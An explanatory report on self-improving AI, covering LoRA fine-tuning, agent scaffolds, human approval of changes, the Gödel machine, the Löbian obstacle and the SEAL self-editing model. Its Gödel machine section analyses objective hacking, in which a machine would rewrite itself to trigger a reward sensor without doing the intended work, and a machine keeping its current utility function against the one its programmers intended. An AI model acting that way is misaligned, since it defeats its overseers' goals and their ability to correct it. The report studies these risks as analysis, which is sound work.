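# Self-editing language models, coding agents that rewrite their own code, and proposed bans on self-modifying AI

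## The parts of an AI system that can change, and who changes them

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself to do better at some later task. Since 2025, researchers have published working systems of this kind built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. SEAL is a language model that writes some of its own training data. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent (a program that writes and repairs software) that repairs its own code. Several proposals would forbid AI from improving itself without human approval. How close these systems come to what the proposals would forbid depends on which part of the system changes and exactly what a person has approved.

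Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea of self-improving AI to a 1959 paper by the British statistician Irving John Good. Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed 1978 as the date. He added that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and that people could get around this by letting it improve itself. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, then expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. Good's proposals lacked a method, and Jürgen Schmidhuber offered one in his 1987 diploma thesis. As Schmidhuber (2020) recalls in *Metalearning Machines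 Learn to Learn (1987-)*, he took genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by varying them and keeping the better ones, and applied it to itself, so that it would breed better ways of breeding programs. Schmidhuber (2017) claims that his thesis was the first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI. In 2003 he followed it with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after a proof that the change will help.

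### Weights, and the ways of training them

A language model calculates how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It produces an answer by adding one piece at a time and recalculating after each. The results depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside its neural network that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and today's leading models have more than a trillion, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines. The weights stay fixed after training ends, so a conversation gives the model new text to work from but doesn't change them.

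Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of data. Each example pairs an input $x$ with a desired output $y$: an article and its summary, say. Training then looks for weights $\Phi$ that make the desired outputs as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model should give a high probability to the right next piece at every position $t$ in every example, given the input and the right pieces before it. Full fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and changes all of them in small steps, in the direction that raises this sum.

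For a large model that is expensive, and every fine-tuned copy takes up as much storage as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the cheaper method that many later systems use. A network keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves an original matrix $W_0$ untouched and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the network calculates with

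$$W = W_0 + BA$$

and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. In GPT-3 such a matrix can have 12,288 rows and as many columns, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, where $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, the two thin matrices hold about 98,000 numbers between them. Engineers call the pair an adapter. For the whole of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then need about 354 gigabytes, original included, where a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original exactly, at least on paper. All this makes it affordable to try many updates to a model's weights and throw most of them away.

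How well the adapter substitutes for full fine-tuning depends on the job. Thinking Machines compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets but fell behind once the data outgrew the adapter's capacity. Even when the two methods score equally, the resulting models may differ. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices.

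Fine-tuning on examples requires someone or something to supply the right answer, while reinforcement learning needs only a score. The model produces several answers to a problem, a scoring program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-scoring answers more probable. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of roughly 10,000 math problems and was rewarded for correct answers. Training compared each attempt with the average for the same problem, so an answer became more probable only if it scored above that average. If each attempt provides one bit of information (right or wrong), the whole run provides about 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter the company trained on that model contains about 3 million numbers. A reward like this can change a model considerably while conveying very little about what the reward's author intended. This makes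 objective hacking possible, in which a system raises the measured score without achieving what the score should measure.

### The program around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To have it carry out tasks, engineers wrap it in an ordinary program, the agent code, which gives the model its prompts, tools and working procedure. Many papers call this program the scaffold or the harness. In a coding agent, for example, the program might send the model a bug report and a list of commands it may use. The model answers with a command, such as one that opens a file. The program runs the command and sends back the result, and the exchange repeats until the software passes its tests or the budget runs out. The model makes every decision about the bug, but the agent code determines what the model sees, what it can do and when it must stop.

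*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, defines an agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\Sigma$ is everything around them: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Under its definition, only a lasting change counts as self-improvement. Reading an error message changes an agent's behavior only until the task ends and the program clears its working state. A note that the agent saves for later tasks does last, and it changes $\Sigma$ because memory is part of $\Sigma$. On a literal reading, then, some ordinary software with a memory already modifies itself, and a ban that doesn't specify which parts it covers could apply to that software.

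When an agent's code changes but the model's weights stay fixed, the model is called frozen. LoRA also "freezes" the original weights, but it adds an adapter, a set of trained numbers that alter what the network calculates. This report therefore counts a model with a new adapter as having changed weights, even if the original file is unchanged.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly uses "AI model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs, and "AI system" for a setup that combines one or more models with other components. Under these definitions, changing an agent's code while its model stays frozen changes the AI system but not the AI model.

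### Three things a system can change

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to repair bugs. Its engineers could change the model's weights by fine-tuning it on last month's successful repairs. If the agent keeps losing its place in long files, they could change the agent code by adding a tool that shows fifty lines at a time.

The remaining part that can change is the improvement procedure, the rules for choosing which version of the agent to change, proposing a change, testing it and deciding what to keep. For example, the company might replace the old version only if the new one fixes more of a hundred test bugs. If the engineers now require the new version to work faster as well, they have changed the improvement procedure. The current agent is unchanged, but the company will keep different versions from then on.

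The notation of Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, makes the difference plain. They write one step of improvement as

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

Here $\Pi_j$ is the agent at step $j$, including its model, context and tools, $\tau_j$ is the record of what it did on a task, and $r_j$ is the feedback it received. Changes to weights and agent code turn $\Pi_j$ into $\Pi_{j+1}$. The procedure $f$ is not part of the agent and stays the same from step to step. A system that could also rewrite $f$ would be improving the way it improves, which was Schmidhuber's goal in 1987. Much of the alarm about self-improving machines concerns this case.

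Weights and agent code also differ in how much changing them can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that a model's weights limit its performance, so when the weights are frozen, better agent code can bring performance closer to that limit but cannot raise it. SEAL is not bound by this limit because it uses text the model generates to update the weights. The assumption also leaves open how much agent code can improve performance within the limit. Ren and colleagues argue that changes to the scaffold alone can alter an agent's behaviour substantially, and are usually faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that updates both weights and agent code.

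A programmer who has to approve a new tool can read its code line by line, but nobody can read an update to millions of weights that way, so a reviewer has to look at the training data and the test results instead.

### Who proposes, tests, accepts and sets the goal

Every change of this kind has someone who proposes it, someone who tests it, someone who accepts it, and someone who set the goal by which the others judge it. A person or a program can fill each of these four roles.

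In ordinary fine-tuning, people fill all four roles. When a bank wants its chatbot to answer questions about mortgages, for example, its managers set the goal. An engineer proposes the change by collecting a few thousand good answers and choosing the training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Colleagues test the result on questions that the engineer left out of the training data, and a manager decides whether to release the new version to customers. Software calculates the changes to the weights and may well run the test questions too, but people choose its data and can reject its results. Gao and colleagues say this process differs from what they call self-evolution in its "locus of autonomy": the training algorithm may be the same in both cases, but in the traditional arrangement human engineers curate the data and schedule the updates.

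A program can propose changes to itself while a person does much of the judging, as happened early on with EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. EURISKO stored its rules of thumb as pieces of code, proposed changes to them, and ran the results. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism in Schmidhuber's thesis, report that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. Describing EURISKO as a program that modified its own rules is accurate but omits the user's part.

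Recent systems automate more of the process. In SEAL, the model proposes the change by writing a "self-edit", text that specifies the training data and, optionally, the training settings for updating its own weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent proposes new agent code, automatic tests score it, and a fixed rule determines whether it joins an archive of earlier versions used to produce new ones. People chose the goal in both systems. Gao and colleagues describe evolution without any human intervention as an aspiration of the field, not yet its norm, and their survey includes systems that involve quite different amounts of human work. Because the label "self-improving" does not specify who did what, each system has to be examined separately.

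Acceptance is the role that matters most for a rule about human approval, and a person can exercise it in two ways. In approval of each change, a person reviews and accepts every modification before it takes effect, like a phone owner who reads what each update will change before installing it. In approval of the run, a person authorises the whole experiment once and the system then makes many changes unreviewed, like a phone owner who agrees once to automatic updates.

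A research group that starts a self-improvement experiment on Friday evening and reads the results on Monday has approved the run. It may also have limited the budget, cut the system off from the internet and written the tests carefully. People made these decisions, but nobody reviewed each change before the system built the next one on top of it. Alternatively, the group might review only the final version before anyone uses it, which would catch a bad result but wouldn't stop the intermediate versions from running. If a law requires "human approval" without saying what must be approved, it could mean the run, each change or the final version, and the same experiment could be legal under one reading and forbidden under another.

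## The Gödel machine: rewriting code only after a proof

A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program whenever it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. The person who starts the machine approves the run but none of the rewrites that follow. Schmidhuber (2003) set out the design in *Gödel Machines* and was still revising it in December 2006. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber wanted to spare people the work of inventing better algorithms and proving that they are better, but somebody first has to describe the machine, its surroundings and its goal in formal logic.

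### The initial program and its axioms

A Gödel machine is a computer that runs once, for $T$ steps. Its initial program, $p$, consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which run at the same time. The problem solver interacts with the outside world, for example by steering a robot or looking for a short route through a network. It can be any existing learning algorithm and doesn't have to be a good one. The proof searcher looks for ways to improve $p$. Because the searcher is part of $p$, it can also find improvements to its own search. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the improvement procedure $f$ is inside the program that the machine may rewrite.

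To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs a formal description of itself and its situation. Its programmers supply this as axioms, statements it uses without proof. The hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the counter that tracks the current instruction goes up by one at every step unless the program jumps elsewhere. The reward axioms assign a value to inputs and a penalty to actions and computing time. In another of his examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The environment axioms limit how the outside world can respond to the machine's actions. They may be loose (the world follows some unknown probability distribution from a very large set) or so strict that every response is predictable. The programmers also include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and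 probability, and the memory's initial contents.

That record includes $p$, and $p$ contains the record. Schmidhuber points out that this apparent circularity is no real obstacle, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

The remaining axioms define the utility $u$, the quantity that the machine tries to make as large as possible. Schmidhuber's usual choice is expected future reward:

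$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the complete contents of the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. The sum runs from the current step to the end of the machine's lifetime, and $E_{\mu}$ is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Programmers could choose a different quantity, such as the worst-case reward, as long as they can write it as a formula.

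### From a candidate rewrite to a switch

The proof searcher runs many short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique writes a candidate rewrite called "switchprog", a program that would alter $p$ if the machine ran it. The technique also builds a proof line by line. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record what it has observed in part of the memory, since running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its result. No instruction lets it add a line that doesn't follow, so checking a proof is trivial and the difficulty is in finding one.

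The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit}(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is a single bit in memory that starts at 0, and $\oplus$ means "with this bit set as shown". The left side is the utility if the machine runs switchprog at time $t_1$, and the right side is the utility if it keeps running $p$ unchanged, still solving problems and searching for proofs. To justify a rewrite, the machine has to prove that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search.

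The formula specifies a time because checking and switching take time. A proof completed at step 7,000,000 might concern a switch at step 7,005,000. The machine first checks that it can still set the bit before then. If it can, it sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to switchprog. Otherwise the search continues. Schmidhuber's design doesn't include a step for human review. An engineer who wanted to review each rewrite would need a $t_1$ late enough to leave time for reading, and the proof would have to account for the delay.

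Once switchprog is running, it can overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and even the axioms. Schmidhuber expects many rewrites to be more modest, such as giving the problem solver a larger share of the computing time or trying candidate proofs in a different order. But he also describes a machine with a 100-year life that spends ten years building faster hardware for itself, and another that deletes its proof searcher because its reward comes from repeating a single action forever.

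### The Global Optimality Theorem

A machine that takes the first improvement it finds could easily miss a better one. Suppose $p$ would earn 100 units of reward if it never changed, a candidate rewrite would earn 110, and the searcher would find a rewrite worth 150 a little later. Taking the 110 looks like a mistake. Theorem 4.1 of Schmidhuber's paper, the Global Optimality Theorem, rules out such mistakes if the axioms are consistent and the utility is a formula the machine can reason about. Running a switchprog with a proven target theorem then has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different switchprog.

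The proof is short. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so it would find the later rewrite and run it. The utility of "do not switch" is the expected reward over that whole future. In the example, this is 150, not 100, so the machine cannot prove that 110 is better. The smaller rewrite could still pass if it left the searcher in place, because the machine could then make the larger rewrite too and end up with, say, 155. The right-hand side of the target theorem already includes every later rewrite that the searcher might find, so the machine doesn't have to compare them one by one.

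The rewrite is "optimal" only in the sense that it is the best choice for a machine with this proof searcher and these axioms. A programmer might know of a far better program that the searcher would never find.

The same reasoning covers changes to the searcher. A new searcher affects every later rewrite, so the machine's proof must account for those effects before the machine installs it. Schmidhuber concludes that nobody needs to build a second system to improve the searcher, or a third to improve the second.

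He also offers a looser target theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, which lets the machine change itself once it has proved that the change won't make things worse. In his example, an agent finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can quickly prove that it should leave now, and it can plan the details on the way.

Both assumptions behind the theorem are hard for programmers to satisfy. Inconsistent axioms allow a proof of any statement, including a target theorem for a rewrite that wipes the machine's memory. Consistent axioms can still be false. If the environment axioms for a delivery robot leave out ice, the robot may correctly derive that driving faster is better and then slide off the road. Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by having the machine prove statements about probabilities and expected values, and he suggests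 treating error-prone hardware the same way. This covers risks that the programmers described, but it doesn't protect the machine from a false axiom.

### An easy proof and an expensive search

Some target theorems might be easy to prove. Suppose a machine will call one subroutine of its proof searcher ten million more times, at 200 steps a call, and a rewrite that takes 50,000 steps to make would cut each call to 100 steps. The rewrite would save a billion steps, 20,000 times the number needed to make it. The machine only has to prove which side of the target theorem is larger, and the faster program can do the same work as the old one with almost a billion steps to spare. It doesn't need to calculate the expected reward on either side, which might be hopeless in a complicated world. These numbers are illustrative, but Schmidhuber's own example of a case where the proof may be easy also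 involves doubling a subroutine's speed.

Finding a proof is another matter, even a short one. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof techniques according to a prior probability, which falls as the techniques get longer. In a language with $K$ instructions, a technique $w$ that is $l(w)$ instructions long has the prior

$$P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$$

The search proceeds in phases. Phase $i$ runs every technique $w$ whose prior $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^{i}P(w)$ steps each. This allowance doubles with each phase, so every technique eventually gets as many steps as it needs, but long ones get them much later.

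Suppose, again as an illustration, that the language has 4 instructions and that the technique that finds the proof is 10 instructions long and needs 1,000 steps. Its prior is $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million, so the searcher gives it about one step in every million. A thousand steps of useful work then cost about a billion steps of search:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{4^{-10}} = 1{,}000 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{9}$$

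The technique gets its thousandth step in phase 30. By then the search may have run up to about two billion steps, which would take a second or two on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. The search would take about 13 days if the technique were 20 instructions long, and more than 36,000 years if it were 30 instructions long.

Schmidhuber nevertheless calls the initial search optimal, in a sense common in computer science that ignores constant factors. On harder problems the technique will need more steps, but the search will still take about a million times as long as the technique alone. He knows that such constants matter in practice, and criticises earlier methods by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter because they have hidden slowdowns that typically exceed a factor of $10^{1000}$ and use proof searchers that can never improve themselves. A Gödel machine can reduce its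 slowdown by rewriting its searcher, but the slow initial searcher has to find that rewrite first.

The machine can speed up its search by storing techniques that have worked before and spending half its search time on extending them. Programmers can also add useful theorems to the initial axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Schmidhuber ends the paper by asking which theorems those should be.

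### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A target theorem could be one of them, in which case the machine would skip a rewrite that would have helped. Rice's theorem looks even more damaging. Roughly, it rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program's behaviour has a given property, except for properties that every program has or none has. Schmidhuber agrees that one can construct environments and utilities for which a Gödel machine never proves a target theorem. But he argues that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in a limited life. This is a good, if limited, answer. Proving that one particular subroutine is faster than another doesn't require a procedure that works for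 all programs.

His more general reply is that where a rewrite has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This is less convincing, because people adopt unproven improvements all the time. A programmer might switch to a new bug-finding tool because it found more bugs last month, without proof that it will find more next month. A Gödel machine could not switch unless its axioms allowed it to derive a higher expected utility from last month's results.

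Schmidhuber had worked on the empirical approach in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a program modify itself and periodically undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because a change that has measurably helped may not be the best one available.

### Trusting a successor

A more technical difficulty arises when the machine tries to install a new proof searcher that uses the same axioms. The new searcher will make further rewrites, and the old machine has to prove that those will be good too. An engineer could easily argue that they will be improvements because the new machine rewrites itself only after a proof, and whatever it proves is true. The machine cannot use this argument because it cannot prove that everything provable from its own axioms is true.

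Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply the obstacle to Gödel machines. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which studies the safety of advanced AI.

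Let $T$ be the present machine's axioms and $T'$ its successor's, and write $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ for "$T'$ proves $\varphi$". The engineer's argument requires $T$ to prove, for every statement $\varphi$ that might come up,

$$\Box_{T'}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

In words, if the successor can prove a statement, the statement is true. Now suppose that the successor keeps the same axioms, so that $T' = T$, and let $\varphi$ be the false statement $0 = 1$. The formula then amounts to the claim that $T$ never proves $0 = 1$, which means that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, axioms of this strength can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent. Löb's theorem extends the result to every other statement:

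$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. If $T$ has the general principle as an axiom, it proves every statement, including, in Fallenstein and Soares' model, that the machine's default plan is the worst possible plan.

They also give an example that needs hardly any logic, the procrastination paradox. A machine's goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. If it relies on its own later reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it may as well wait. The same argument applies at every later step, so the machine never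 presses the button. Any successful way around the Löbian obstacle must also avoid this paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares find a problem with each side of the target theorem for a close model of the Gödel machine. On the left, the machine cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent, so the natural proof that the successor will do well fails. On the right, carrying on with $p$ means keeping a searcher whose axioms the machine cannot prove consistent. An inconsistent searcher could approve any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that switching is strictly better than carrying on.

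None of this refutes the Global Optimality Theorem, which concerns only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. A machine that never finds such a proof satisfies the theorem but never improves. The faster subroutine may escape the problem, because if the new program does exactly what the old one would have done, only sooner, the machine might compare the two without showing that either is trustworthy. That argument wouldn't cover a searcher that works differently, and even a faster copy of the same program may act differently where the world reacts to timing.

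Logicians have found partial ways around the obstacle. One is to give each successor weaker axioms. The systems start with ordinary set theory, $T_0$, and each system $T_{n+1}$ adds the axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. A machine that uses $T_7$ can then trust a successor that uses $T_6$, but after seven rewrites it reaches $T_0$ and cannot justify another in this way. A more promising method, due to Fallenstein, uses an endless sequence of systems in which each can trust the next about a limited class of statements, including "The AI does not destroy the world up to step $\ell$" for every $\ell$. This lets an agent keep rewriting itself indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares made the method work for a variant of their own model but had difficulty extending it to Gödel machines, and they described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

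Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask the wider question of how a machine can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. This problem doesn't depend on formal proofs. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

### Progress by the stated utility

Even a machine with true axioms and no trouble from Löb's theorem would only make progress by the utility that its programmers wrote down. In the earlier example, an axiom adds 3 to the reward whenever two input bits read 1. Suppose the bits come from a warehouse sensor, and the programmers meant to reward the machine for each parcel it delivers. If waving a robot arm in front of the sensor sets the bits more often than delivering parcels does, the machine may be able to prove that a rewrite that waves the arm all day has higher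 utility. Checking the proof again wouldn't prevent this objective hacking, because the proof is valid and the mistake is in the axiom.

Schmidhuber considers the narrower worry that the machine might give itself a "bogus" utility function with large rewards it hasn't earned. He replies that it can't, because it may change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful according to the current one. This rule protects the current utility function whether it is good or bad. If the machine in the warehouse found the utility function its programmers had intended, it would normally have to reject it, because adopting it would mean less arm-waving and so less reward by the old measure.

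People keep only one of the four roles in a change, which is to set the goal. The program proposes each rewrite, tests it by searching for a proof, and accepts it if it finds one. The programmers influence later changes only through the axioms, the utility function and the initial program, which they have to get right before the run begins.

### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementations existed yet, and that they would probably require a careful choice of axioms and of the initial proof searcher. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber began working on implementations at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink still described the implementation as ongoing work.

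By then Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source code and memory. Sleight divides a program's work into tiny blocks and can interrupt the program between any two of them, or about 50 million times a second on a desktop computer of the time. A process in Sleight can easily cripple itself, but it cannot crash the system that runs it. Steunebrink considered self-inspection at any moment to be a solved part of the problem.

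The proofs were harder. Steunebrink was still working on a formal description of how Sleight executes programs, which had to be part of a program that Sleight was running. Automated reasoning usually assumes that the facts don't change during the reasoning, but here they include the prover's own state, which changes as it runs. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He reported no case in which the machine had proved a rewrite useful and carried it out.

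Schmidhuber wasn't optimistic that somebody could start a Gödel machine and just wait. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time with such systems as they grow, testing them now and then and correcting them where necessary. The Darwin Gödel Machine lacks most of that supervision, but it does replace the proof with benchmark tests. Schmidhuber has moved in the same direction. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which he wrote with Wang, Piękos and colleagues, uses coding agents that edit their own code to approximate an optimal self-improving machine.

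## SEAL: a language model that writes its own training data

SEAL changes a language model on the basis of better test scores, without the proof that a Gödel machine needs before it changes itself. The model writes some training data, and a program trains a copy of the model on that data and tests the copy. If the copy does well, further training makes the model more likely to write similar data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* in June 2025 and published the work later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

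Zweiger and colleagues compare language models to students, who often rewrite a lecture as notes, such as summaries or diagrams, before an exam instead of rereading it. Engineers usually fine-tune a model on a text as it stands, whether or not the model learns well from that form. The researchers wanted to find out whether a model could write better study material for itself, and whether training could make it better at this.

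SEAL has two loops. The inner loop applies one self-edit to the weights, and the outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits.

### One passage through the inner loop

Each exercise is a pair $(C, \tau)$. The context $C$ is what the model may read, such as an encyclopedia passage. The test $\tau$ is what the updated model has to do, such as answering a few questions about the passage. The model doesn't see the questions when it writes its self-edit.

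For example, the model might receive this invented passage: "The Marrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871, after three ships had sunk off the point in one winter. It burned whale oil until 1903." SEAL prompts the model to "produce a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". The model might write that the lighthouse burned whale oil for 32 years, that it was built because of the shipwrecks, and that it was already in use in 1880. This list is the self-edit, $SE$. The technique comes from deductive closure training, an earlier method that SEAL co-developer Ekin Akyürek also worked on.

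A program splits the list at the line breaks, so that each statement becomes a separate training text, and adds the original passage. Fine-tuning on these texts turns the weights $\theta$ into new weights:

$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which here means training on whole statements with no separate input. To limit computation, Zweiger and colleagues train a LoRA adapter of rank 32 and make ten passes through the texts.

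The updated copy then answers a question such as "What did the Marrow Point lighthouse burn in 1890?" without access to the passage. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, compares the answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong.

During SEAL's training, the program then throws away the updated copy, and the facts about the lighthouse are lost with it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the same arrangement, in which each self-edit changes a clone of the current model and leaves the original unchanged. A model in real use would have to keep $\theta'$ and apply the next self-edit to it, which gradually damages what the model learned from earlier self-edits.

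### Training the model to write better self-edits

The outer loop does change the original weights. At round $t$ it tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{SE\sim \text{LM}_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\,r(SE,\tau,\theta_t)\,\big]\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one self-edit. The inner average runs over all the self-edits that the model might write for a context, and the outer average runs over all the exercises in the data set $\mathcal{D}$. Because of the minus sign, making this quantity smaller makes the average reward larger. The reward itself has only two values:

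$$r(SE,\tau,\theta_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if training on } SE \text{ improves the model's score on } \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unusually, $r$ depends on $\theta_t$. A correct answer to a math problem is correct no matter which version of the model produced it, but a self-edit might help one version and do nothing for a later one that already knows the facts in it. Rewards from earlier rounds therefore become outdated. To avoid this, Zweiger and colleagues have the current model write new self-edits in every round and test them on that same model.

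The researchers first tried two standard reinforcement learning methods: GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, and PPO, which limits how far one update can shift the model's behaviour. Training was unstable with both, though they don't say why, and they settled on a simpler method, ReST-EM. The model writes several self-edits for each context, the program keeps the ones that worked, and the model trains to imitate them.

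This looks cruder than reinforcement learning, but with a reward of 0 or 1 it comes to much the same thing. Suppose the model writes $M$ self-edits for each of $N$ contexts, and $r_{ij}$ is the reward for self-edit $j$ on context $i$. The best direction in which to change the weights is then approximately the one that most quickly raises

$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{(i,j)\,:\,r_{ij}=1}\log P_{\theta}(SE_{ij}\mid C_i)$$

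Only successful self-edits contribute to the sum, because a failed one has a reward of 0. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the same kind of sum, here with the passage as the input and a successful self-edit as the desired output. The formula is approximate partly because it treats each reward as fixed. Changing the weights also changes how much a given self-edit helps, but the reward comes from a whole cycle of training and marking, which nobody can differentiate through.

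Imitating only the winning self-edits also gives the model no signal about how badly the others failed, and the model can only copy what it has already written. For the passages, Zweiger and colleagues tightened the rule to reward only the best of five self-edits, so each passage supplies exactly one example, even if all five were poor. With two rounds of 50 passages, the outer loop's whole training set was 100 self-edits.

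### The knowledge test

For the passages, Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Readers normally have the passage in front of them when they answer, but here the model had to answer from memory.

In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. A score based on a handful of questions depends partly on luck, so the program ran the training and the test three times for every self-edit and averaged the results. After two rounds, the researchers tested the model on 974 questions about 200 other passages. The two sets shared some topics but no passages.

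The table gives the share of correct answers. In the middle column, the model trains on one passage and answers the questions about it. In the right column, it trains once on material from all 200 passages, with five self-edits for each, and then answers all 974 questions.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
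| Passage and the model's own list, without outer-loop training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL: passage and the model's own list, after outer-loop training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The base model gets almost a third of the questions right without any passage, probably because it learned much of Wikipedia during its original training. Training on the bare passage adds 0.8 points, or about eight questions. Including the model's own list of implications adds another 6.2 points, and the outer loop adds 7.3 more. So nearly half of SEAL's gain over the bare passage comes from listing implications, a technique that was already known.

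Even after all this, the model gets more than half of the questions wrong about a passage it has just trained on. Zweiger and colleagues chose SQuAD because the base model understands the passages well when they are in the prompt, so for questions about a single short text, pasting it in works better. SEAL is more interesting for material that doesn't fit into a prompt, which the test with 200 passages is meant to imitate. In that test, the outer loop adds 2.8 points, or about 27 questions, to what the model achieves by training on its own lists without it. The gain is modest, but it shows that the skill carried over to many passages at once, since the model had practised only on single ones.

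The comparison with GPT-4.1, which attracted the most attention, is between the lists that the two models wrote as study material. Qwen answered the questions in every row of the table, while GPT-4.1 only wrote study material and marked the answers. The test therefore doesn't show that Qwen knows more than GPT-4.1, although MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* reports that the method let a small model outperform much larger ones. Qwen's lead on single passages is 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of about 1.6 points for a score near 47% on that many questions. It is fairer to call this a tie, which is still impressive for a model as small as Qwen2.5-7B.

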